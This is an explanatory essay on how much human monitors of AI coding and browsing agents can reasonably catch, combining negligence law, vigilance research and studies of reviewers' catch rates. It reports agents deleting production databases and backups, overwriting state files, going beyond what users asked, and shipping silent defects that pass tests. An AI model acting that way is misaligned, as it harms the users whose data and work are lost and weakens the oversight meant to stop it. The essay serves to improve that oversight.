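# Setting a reasonable standard of vigilance for people who monitor AI agents

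## The monitor's job and the legal test of reasonable care

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, moving money or changing records. Some of these actions do damage, and many organisations rely on a monitor to catch them. The monitor is a person who reviews what an agent does and can stop, reverse or report it. How much a monitor can fairly be expected to catch depends partly on human attention and arithmetic. It is also a legal question, because whoever bears the loss from a harmful action may sue. Negligence law judges conduct by the standard of reasonable care, which is what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances.

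### What the monitor sees

Suppose a coding agent asks to run the command "terraform destroy". Terraform builds and removes cloud infrastructure, and this command removes everything, including databases, that is listed in the state file, Terraform's record of what exists. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause for approval before running a command. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the monitor a short description of the action, the text of the command and the question whether to proceed. The monitor can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again about this kind of command; yes, and leave later approvals to an automatic check; or no. An automatic check is software, often itself an AI model, that scores an agent's actions for risk and may block or flag them. A flagged action is one that such a check, or a fixed rule, has sent to a monitor.

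A prompt of this form shows the command but not the contents of the state file, and whether the command is routine or disastrous depends on those contents. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes an incident on 26 February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of his existing infrastructure and began to build it again. He noticed a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which covered a live course platform. The agent then said it would switch to "terraform destroy" because this was cleaner than deleting items one by one. This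 seemed logical to him, so he let it run.

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the small setup mistake on the new laptop. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had read the announcement and thought about it, but he misjudged it because he had missed an event several steps earlier.

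A monitor has as much time as other work allows if the agent waits for an answer, but may have almost none if it doesn't. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, reports that an agent misread a routine task and deleted the data in nine seconds, and that the company, which makes rental management software, was down for 30 hours.

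### Before, during and after the action

Approval before an action is the only kind of review that reliably comes in time, but it constantly interrupts the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Anthropic infers that many people approve single commands by reflex. In auto mode, an automatic check decides instead, and manual approvals return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

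In live watching, the agent works without waiting for approval while the monitor follows along and can interrupt. People seem to move towards this as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a report on Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, describes experienced users who stop approving each step, let the agent run, in some cases for more than forty minutes, and interrupt more often when something looks odd. Whether interrupting helps depends on speed. Grigorev's first interruption cancelled the mistaken build, though some resources already existed, and a monitor could stop a nine-second deletion only by luck. Monitors also detect less the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

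An audit examines actions after they have taken effect. Anthropic ran one on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a reversible change to local files and 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates an agent's error from an action the user ordered. Organisations learn from the cases that audits supply. An internal log at Anthropic, for example, includes an agent that deleted shared code branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Whether an organisation can repair the harm an audit finds depends on the kind of harm. It can restore deleted data from a backup, but it cannot make source code private again once the code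 has become public.

### Why most flags are false

Any review has four possible outcomes. Stopping a harmful action is a catch, and letting it run is a miss. Flagging a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting it run is a correct pass. When an automatic check and a monitor work in sequence, one action can have an outcome at each stage. If the check flags a harmless command and the monitor then approves it, the false alarm is followed by a correct pass, and the only harm is a delay. If the check flags a harmful command and the monitor approves it, the result is still a miss.

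An invented firm, with figures chosen for illustration, shows the proportions involved. Its agents take 20,000 actions a day, 10 of which would each cause a $5,000 loss. It pays two monitors $500 a day each to review the actions its automatic check flags. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports that Anthropic's own check, on real traffic, flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. Suppose the firm's check has the same error rates. Its average day would then look like this.

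| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 80 | 19,910 | 19,990 |
| All actions | about 88 | about 19,912 | 20,000 |

The check is right about 99.6% of harmless actions, and yet nine flags in ten are false. The cause is the rarity of harm. There are 1,999 harmless actions for each harmful one, so even a tiny error rate among the harmless produces more flags than the harmful actions can. If r is the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of those that the check flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then the chance that a flagged action is harmful is

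rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

With r = 0.0005, s = 0.83 and f = 0.004, this comes to 9.4%. A cruder check that flagged 5% of harmless actions would send the monitors about 1,000 flags a day, of which one in 120 would be real. For half of all flags to be real, the check could wrongly flag no more than one harmless action in 2,400. Monitors therefore approve most of the actions they review, and are usually right to do so. A high approval rate is weak evidence of whether a monitor would stop a harmful action.

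### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of private wrongs, that covers careless injury. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that a negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than the law requires, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law recognises. Duty is rarely disputed, since courts now define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others.

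Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. For a monitor, the "but for" requirement can decide the case. If a deletion takes nine seconds and no prompt precedes it, even a fully attentive monitor would probably have been too late to stop it, and any fault lies with whoever let the agent run such commands without asking for approval.

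The requirement of harm also rules out many claims. The harm in a negligence case is usually bodily injury or property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits, and leave them to contract law, although claims over data breaches have become a notable exception. A customer whose business stalls during an outage may therefore have a claim in contract but not in negligence. If the invented firm loses $5,000 of its own money, no outsider has a claim, but the firm has just as much reason to prevent the loss.

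A monitor's vigilance matters when a court decides whether the duty of care was breached. The standard is objective, so the court asks what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was capable of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire, tried to reduce the danger and made it worse. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable for his neighbour's burnt cottages. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes explained in 1881 that a clumsy man's slips trouble his neighbours as much as guilty ones would. The standard does vary with the role. Choi writes that a court might expect a doctorate's worth of knowledge from someone who builds AI models and much less from someone who cleans the data. Following industry custom is not a complete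 defence, because the whole industry may be careless.

None of this settles how alert a reasonable person is. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, illustrates the difficulty with the driver of a partly automated car, who must watch for long periods and then take over at once. People can stay alert under those conditions, but only with extraordinary effort. A court could demand that effort as a skill the task requires, or it could hold that the law should not require a reasonable person to do what psychologists find the average person cannot. Selbst considers both positions defensible. The stricter one would discourage people from using the technology, while the laxer one would leave more injured people without compensation. Courts have traditionally been strict about unintended lapses of attention by people who were trying to be careful.

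### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of what reasonable care requires comes from a case about an absent watchman, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 two men working from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a pier. The ropes failed and the barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in one of them, the Anna C, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

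Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, first separated the damage by cause. The bargee's absence had nothing to do with the collision, since the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him about the ropes. It did lead to the sinking, because he would have found the hole and called for help. Whether the barge's owner should bear part of that loss depended on whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, and for this Hand named three variables: the probability of harm (P), the gravity of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

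B < P × L.

A storm or a crowded harbour raises P. Hand also considered the burden on the bargee, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that, in a harbour that busy in wartime, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had some excuse for being away. It did not decide whether he had to be aboard at night. The case that introduced the formula therefore set hours of watch for a human monitor and made his employer bear the cost of his absence.

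The invented firm can apply the same test to a single review. Over an eight-hour day, a monitor costs about a dollar a minute, so a five-minute review is a burden of roughly $5. A flagged action has a 9.4% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, an expected loss of $470. If the monitors' catch rate, the share of harmful actions shown to them that they stop, is one half, reviewing a flagged action prevents $235 of loss on average, far more than the review costs. An action that the check did not flag has an expected loss of about 43 cents, well below the $5 burden. The firm would therefore be careless not to review flagged actions, but the formula doesn't justify having a person spend five minutes on each unflagged one.

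Courts seldom have such exact numbers in real cases. According to *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, Hand himself warned in a later case that the factors are hard to estimate. The paper also cites a reply that insurers may have the best information for estimating them. Where the law imposes a heightened standard of care, courts have required precautions that cost more than their expected benefit.

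The main objection to the formula concerns the purpose of negligence law. The legal scholar Richard Posner developed the formula into a general theory in which damages exist to give people the right incentive to invest in safety, and the injured person receives the money only as an inducement to sue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view of Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman, who hold that a negligence claim concerns a wrong that one person did to another. They argue that Posner can explain why the defendant should pay and why the claimant should receive money, but not why the defendant owes it to the claimant. On their view, known as corrective justice, reasonable care is what people may demand of each other for the safety of their bodies and property. If they are right, a firm that wipes a customer's records has not fully answered the customer by showing that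 prevention would have cost more than the records were worth. Economists reply that courts hear claims between two parties for practical reasons, as they do in American antitrust cases, where the aim is plainly regulation. The dispute remains open, but a deployer that skipped a cheap precaution against a large and likely loss will struggle to defend itself on either theory. The formula is therefore safer to use for setting the minimum level of care than the maximum.

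### Three parties who may be at fault

A precaution that is easy for one party can be impossible for another. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a doctor who must verify an AI tool's reading of a scan when the tool relies on patterns that human eyes cannot see. The doctor's burden is in effect infinite, so the doctor is not at fault under the formula, and the question becomes whether the people who set the task were.

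The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and assigns its monitors. Employers share liability for their employees' carelessness in the course of the job, so the deployer is usually liable for a monitor's fault too. The deployer can also be at fault itself, for the monitor's workload or training, or for the permissions it gave the agent. Selbst warns that users of AI should not be able to shed their duty of care by buying a fancier computer and leaving its maker liable. The developer, the organisation that builds the agent or the model behind it, owes care in design and testing. Choi gives little weight to the defence that the model acted on its own and so broke the chain of causation. Htin wants the law to require deployers to fit oversight to human abilities and developers to prove their systems robust. Some statutes already impose duties of oversight.

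Grigorev, who was both monitor and deployer, called the deletion his own fault. As monitor, he allowed a command for which the agent had given a plausible reason. As deployer, he had put a new website into the same setup as the live platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and he added deletion protection and independent backups only after the deletion. Under the Hand formula, his choices as deployer are much harder to defend than his decision to allow the command.

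Reasonable vigilance therefore has to be judged for the monitor, the firm and the developer. For a monitor at the invented firm, the test is whether a reasonable person with the same few lines of text and the same amount of time would have stopped the command. The firm is responsible for whether two people could review 88 flags a day that carefully. The developer is responsible for whether the agent showed them enough information, and waited long enough, for their review to affect what it did.

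## How attention fails in monitoring work

The invented firm's catch rate of one half is an average over a working day, so it does not show the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. Psychologists have studied this effect since the Second World War, when British radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The operators had extensive training and every reason to try hard, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the work of tank crews.

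### Mackworth's clock test

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the task. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip, and there were 12 in 20 minutes. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

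Although the task sounds easy, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and kept falling slowly over the remaining hour and a half. People who took the break recovered completely. In many later experiments, the decline ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. The starting level and the size of the fall vary a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories whose tasks had about 30 targets an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

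Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. He told one group to expect a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came. He warned another group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and to expect more skips then. The warning made no difference, which is discouraging for firms that hope to keep monitors alert by briefing them about the risks.

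All these curves are group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the group's smooth curve, so the research does not establish how many minutes a particular monitor can work before becoming unreliable.

### Three ways to miss more

A fall in the catch rate can have several causes, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain how signal detection theory separates two of them. Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target. Harmless items give little on average and targets give more, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence the observer needs before reporting a target, measured here from the midpoint between the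 averages. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, then

share of targets caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless items wrongly reported = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The third cause is the lapse, an unintended failure of attention or execution by someone who is trying to be careful. An observer who looks away or starts to daydream reports nothing for a while, no matter what appears. Any of the three causes can produce the same fall in the catch rate.

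| | d′ | c | Items missed through lapses | Targets caught | Harmless items wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 3 | 0.5 | none | 84% | 2.3% |
| Stricter criterion | 3 | 1.0 | none | 69% | 0.6% |
| Lower sensitivity | 2 | 0.5 | none | 69% | 6.7% |
| Lapses | 3 | 0.5 | 18% | 69% | 1.9% |

Each cause needs a different remedy. A monitor with a strict criterion still notices that a command looks odd and could learn to act on weaker suspicions. A monitor who has lost sensitivity can no longer tell a dangerous command from a routine one, and a monitor in a lapse has not really read the command. Only false alarms distinguish the three causes, and these are rare. Each of the firm's monitors sees about 40 harmless flagged actions a day and, on these figures, would wrongly stop between none and three of them whichever cause was at work. The firm therefore could not identify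 the cause from one day's records.

Researchers also have trouble telling a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. If observers make almost no false reports at the start of a session, adopting a stricter criterion later lowers their correct detections but cannot lower their false reports much further, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that did not happen.

### What the measurements attribute to each cause

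Psychologists have disagreed since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that Mackworth and Taylor's task required responses far more often.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested the effect of pace by playing people either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In one task the target was a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so people could judge each sound on its own. In the other, the target was a tone slightly louder than usual, which people could recognise only by comparing it with their memory of earlier tones. Over 45 minutes, people caught fewer targets and made fewer false reports in all four conditions, as they would if they had become more reluctant to report a target. Their sensitivity,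 or ability to tell targets from other sounds, fell only when the task was fast and also relied on memory.

A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues suggested that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread. It pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell over the watch in the vast majority of them. The average fall was 0.73 times the random variation in scores. But many of these tasks produced few false reports, and David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that the apparent loss could be an artefact. They asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For a second group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which were as common as the targets and easier to confuse with them. When the researchers compared the targets only with these confusable words, the criterion still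 became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

Critics replied that Thomson's team had left out large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They consider it unwarranted to reject the loss of sensitivity altogether. A newer method avoids some of the difficulty by varying the strength of the targets and plotting the chance of detection against it. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, lower sensitivity flattens it, and lapses lower its ceiling, because an inattentive person misses even obvious targets. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes. Other researchers applied it to a large existing dataset and found lapses instead of the loss of sensitivity reported in the original analysis. Hemmerich and colleagues report that studies since 2021 have confirmed only a stricter criterion and lapses as robust causes.

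The stricter criterion therefore has the best support, and lapses have good recent support. Lost sensitivity probably matters most in fast work that relies on memory. The firm's two monitors, sharing 88 flags over eight hours, would each get one about every 11 minutes, which is very slow by laboratory standards. If they instead split all 20,000 actions and watched live, each would see one about every three seconds, close to the pace at which Parasuraman's listeners lost sensitivity. A monitor also relies on memory when judging a command by what the agent did several steps earlier.

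### Why attention declines

Some psychologists think attention fails because monitoring is too demanding, and others think it fails because monitoring isn't demanding enough. According to the first view, called overload or resource depletion, watching closely for a faint and infrequent signal uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. Performance does decline more over a session in many experiments when the task is harder, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. According to the second view, called underload, monotony leads to boredom, and people either carry on mindlessly or turn their attention to their own thoughts. Participants do report more mind-wandering as a session goes on. In some experiments they also perform worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and better when the task becomes more varied.

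One view implies giving monitors less to do, and the other implies giving them more. Each may be right for part of the range of mental load. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under a moderate load, although a later study did not always reproduce this. Results with complex displays are also mixed. In 1963 Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. Around the same time, Jack Adams and his associates used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout.

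Tired observers improve when they get a reason to try harder. Mackworth's participants did so as soon as they received a telephone message, which could not have restored a mental resource that had simply run out. Rewards also improve performance, but only briefly. These findings fit the opportunity-cost account, in which people constantly and unconsciously weigh the task against whatever else they could be doing, and reduce their effort as the task seems less worthwhile. They also fit a proposal that the brain keeps a small energy reserve, in the form of glycogen, and uses it only when the stakes are high enough. According to a related theory, the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default and people gradually lose the control needed to prevent it. Evidence for that loss of control is still limited.

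None of these theories directly explains why the criterion becomes stricter. Drawing on 30 published studies, A. Craig proposed in 1978 that people begin a session expecting more targets than there are, report too many, and then report fewer until their rate matches the true one. If he is right, part of the decrement is sensible learning. His account explains the effect of rest less well, because someone who returns from a half-hour break still knows how rare the targets are. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover all the findings and that several causes often operate at once.

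### Rare targets

If people adjust to how often targets appear, they should miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested it in 1969 by showing people a row of six discs every two seconds. On some trials one disc was slightly larger than the others, and the researchers varied the share of such trials from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and made fewer false reports. Both changes suggest a stricter criterion. The criterion also became somewhat stricter as the task went on, especially where targets were rare, but sensitivity averaged over all the groups did not change.

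About 9% of the firm's flagged actions are harmful, which is well within the range that Baddeley and Colquhoun tested. Among all its actions, the rate is 0.05%, one-fortieth of the lowest they used. An automatic check saves the monitors time, and because it makes harmful actions more common among those they review, it probably also raises the share of harmful actions that they stop.

Training can offset some of the effect. In several experiments, people who practised with frequent targets later detected more than people who practised with rare ones, whether targets in the test were frequent or rare. A new monitor who learns on ordinary traffic, where targets are rare, gets the less effective kind of practice.

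### Reliable automation and unused skills

A monitor who works alongside an automatic check can make two further mistakes. Automation complacency means checking a machine's work less closely than its error rate warrants. Automation bias means accepting the machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that the problem grows as AI systems improve, because people disengage from a system that seldom fails and are least prepared when it does. They infer this from vigilance research and report no experiment that measures it. The nearest evidence they and others cite comes from nuclear plants, where operators disengage over time, and from automated driving, where drivers detect fewer critical events the longer the car drives itself.

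Arithmetic shows why the inference is plausible. Suppose the firm's check also recommended whether to approve each flagged action, and its recommendation was right 99% of the time. A monitor who reviewed 44 flags a day would see a wrong recommendation about once every two days, or about once a month if the check was right 99.9% of the time. The check's errors would then be rare targets too, and a monitor who always agreed with it would almost never notice a bad result. Sharpe and colleagues add that when several people oversee the same system, each may assume that a colleague or the machine will catch a failure. They know of very little research on this in teams that work with AI.

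Monitors may also lose the skill that review requires, which is built through practice. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, cites two studies in which practice considerably reduced the share of missed signals. In 1981, Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider gave people several hundred trials, until detection became automatic. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the session on the automatic tasks and declined only on tasks that still required deliberate effort. These experiments tested how people gain a skill, not how quickly they lose it. Still, an engineer who once wrote infrastructure commands every day and now only approves an agent's commands gets much less of the practice that made mistakes easy to spot, so a deployer would be unwise to assume that the skill will last.

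### Whether attention declines in real jobs

Sceptics doubt that employers can learn much from the decline in detection seen in laboratory vigilance tasks. Peter Hancock argues that researchers create the decline by making people sit through a pointless watch they did not choose. Teichner had already complained that most experimenters gave participants little practice and gave too little thought to their motivation. When he pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals, he found that detection of stationary signals declined only slightly, and that nearly all of the decline happened within about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger declines for moving or flickering signals partly to tired eyes.

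Experience and high stakes may also help people stay vigilant at work. Some operators of nuclear plants use their knowledge of the plant and its procedures to compensate for the limits of attention. In a study of people who read mammograms, where a miss can mean an untreated cancer, sensitivity did not decline with time.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that researchers have found similar declines in realistic driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Sharpe and colleagues cite a 2026 scoping review, led by Sharpe, that found consistent deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. Experienced lifeguards also declined, though less than novices. Sharpe and colleagues also report very large effects, with time on task often accounting for over 70% of the variance as measured by partial eta squared, which leaves out variance explained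 by other factors in the experiment. This does not mean that people missed 70% of targets or that their catch rate fell by 70%.

The sceptics are right that the size of the decrement depends on the job, and nobody should apply Mackworth's curve directly to a person reviewing an agent's commands. But this is a weaker argument for long watches, because declines appear most consistently in passive, prolonged watching for rare events, and live watching of an agent fits that description better than reading mammograms does. People can also perform poorly without declining, as in the experiments with many signal sources, where they missed many signals from the start but got little worse over several hours. To know how well its monitors perform, a firm has to measure their catch rate as well as how that rate changes over the day.

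### Breaks, rotation, feedback and incentives

Rest has the most direct support. A half-hour break restored Mackworth's participants completely, but much shorter interruptions can also help. In 1958, H. M. Jenkins had people watch a clocklike device for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the light as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

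If the firm adopted that schedule, its monitors would lose about a tenth of their time, worth $100 a day in total. The harmful actions that reach them would cost about $41,500 a day if nobody stopped any. The breaks would pay for themselves if they raised the catch rate by a quarter of a percentage point, provided that the monitors still had time for every flag. By the Hand formula, this is a very cheap precaution. During live watching, however, someone else has to take over or the agent has to pause during each break, because otherwise the agent runs unwatched.

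The evidence on rotation is older and less direct. *Sensory Alternation and Performance in a Vigilance Task* (Gruber, 1963) lists frequent rotation of operators and a second, independent monitor among the remedies that earlier research had established. Gruber's experiment tested switching between senses rather than rotating operators. Eight high-school students spent two hours at a time detecting tenth-of-a-second interruptions in a line on a screen, in a tone, or in both at once, with 20 interruptions an hour. In another condition, they switched between the line and the tone every 30 minutes. Switching helped to maintain detection, but response times still lengthened in every condition. With only eight participants, the experiment modestly supports moving monitors between different kinds of work.

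In Mackworth's experiments, feedback on results could reduce or even eliminate the decrement. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* found that feedback can also make people slower to respond, which matters if an agent will not wait. People who monitor AI agents seldom get prompt feedback in ordinary work, because the damage from a wrongly approved command may not be noticed for weeks. Employers can provide feedback through seeded tests, in which they place known harmful items among real ones, without real effect, to measure how many the monitor catches. Gruber lists artificial signals of this kind as another established remedy. They also make targets less rare, which should discourage monitors from adopting an overly strict criterion.

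Incentives have helped less, since rewards during a watch improve performance only briefly. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that motivation has a real but modest effect and cannot reliably overcome the limits of attention. They reach a similar conclusion about caffeine and the stimulant modafinil, which can substantially reduce the decrement but do not eliminate it. Control over the pace of work is more promising, since people perform better when they decide when the next item appears. Monitors have that control when they work through a queue of paused actions, but not when they watch a running agent.

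## What people catch when they review AI agents

Participants in vigilance experiments know what to look for, such as a clock hand that moves two steps at once. People who review AI agents have to judge commands, code or web pages without knowing what form a mistake will take. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how many of these mistakes people catch, and their figures range from about one in twenty to two in three.

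### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest trial was a seeded test run for Anthropic, which had a product to promote. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

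Of the testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Ordinary users reject 3% of their permission prompts, so the testers were only four or five times as likely to refuse an obviously dangerous command as users are to refuse an everyday one.

Anthropic also compared the check's decisions with the testers' command by command. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester blocked. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands the check missed, whereas testers stopped about 15% of the commands the check blocked. If a person had reviewed everything the check allowed, the misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110.

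Anthropic published these results when it made the automatic check the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and approving every prompt was probably the quickest way to finish a paid task. Developers whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the command was blatant, and people who know someone is evaluating them usually take more care.

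Real users' habits give little reason to expect a much higher catch rate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

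Prompts can also be hard to judge however carefully someone reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

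This may help explain why the same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often, describe the work in ordinary language and determine whether users will get what they wanted. People can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems.

### Readable descriptions and frequent problems

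People did far better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. One group of 34 approved or denied every action after reading a plain description that gave the amount, recipient or data involved. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

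Overreach includes harmless actions as well as harmful ones, and the approval rates reflect this. In this group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet or read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

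The study's conditions were nearly ideal for a monitor. It took about 11 minutes, nearly four in ten prompts concerned overreach, and the prompts required no technical knowledge to understand. Even so, excluding the phone call, people approved about a third of the overreach.

For a second group, an automatic check approved eight harmless actions and left ten actions for people to decide, seven of which were overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that reviewed everything, even though people usually find a larger share of targets when targets are common. A check that removes harmless actions saves people time, but it may not help them recognise overreach.

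A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach the agent asked them about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action separately. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. All three groups felt highly in control.

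### Defects that pass the tests

Monitors also review finished work, where no prompt points to the part that might be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks, made an error that caused the supplied tests to fail on two, and introduced a silent defect, an error that the tests did not expose, on the other two. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could submit it, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

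People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 65 of the 71, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so few of the failures came from doing nothing. The difficulty was in what they checked. In 23 attempts, they did something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence that exposed the defect. People understood the evidence in 30 attempts and fixed the defect in 26 of them. In two other attempts, people fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code themselves.

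In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a person first had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

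People seldom knew when they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer therefore cannot identify poor reviews by asking monitors how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked is slightly more useful, if the deployer compares each answer with the same person's usual rating. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

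The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. But people also rely on tests outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who use coding agents sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

### Better displays

If people miss errors because the evidence is hard to find, a clearer display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of this idea led by Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

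The first study tested the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

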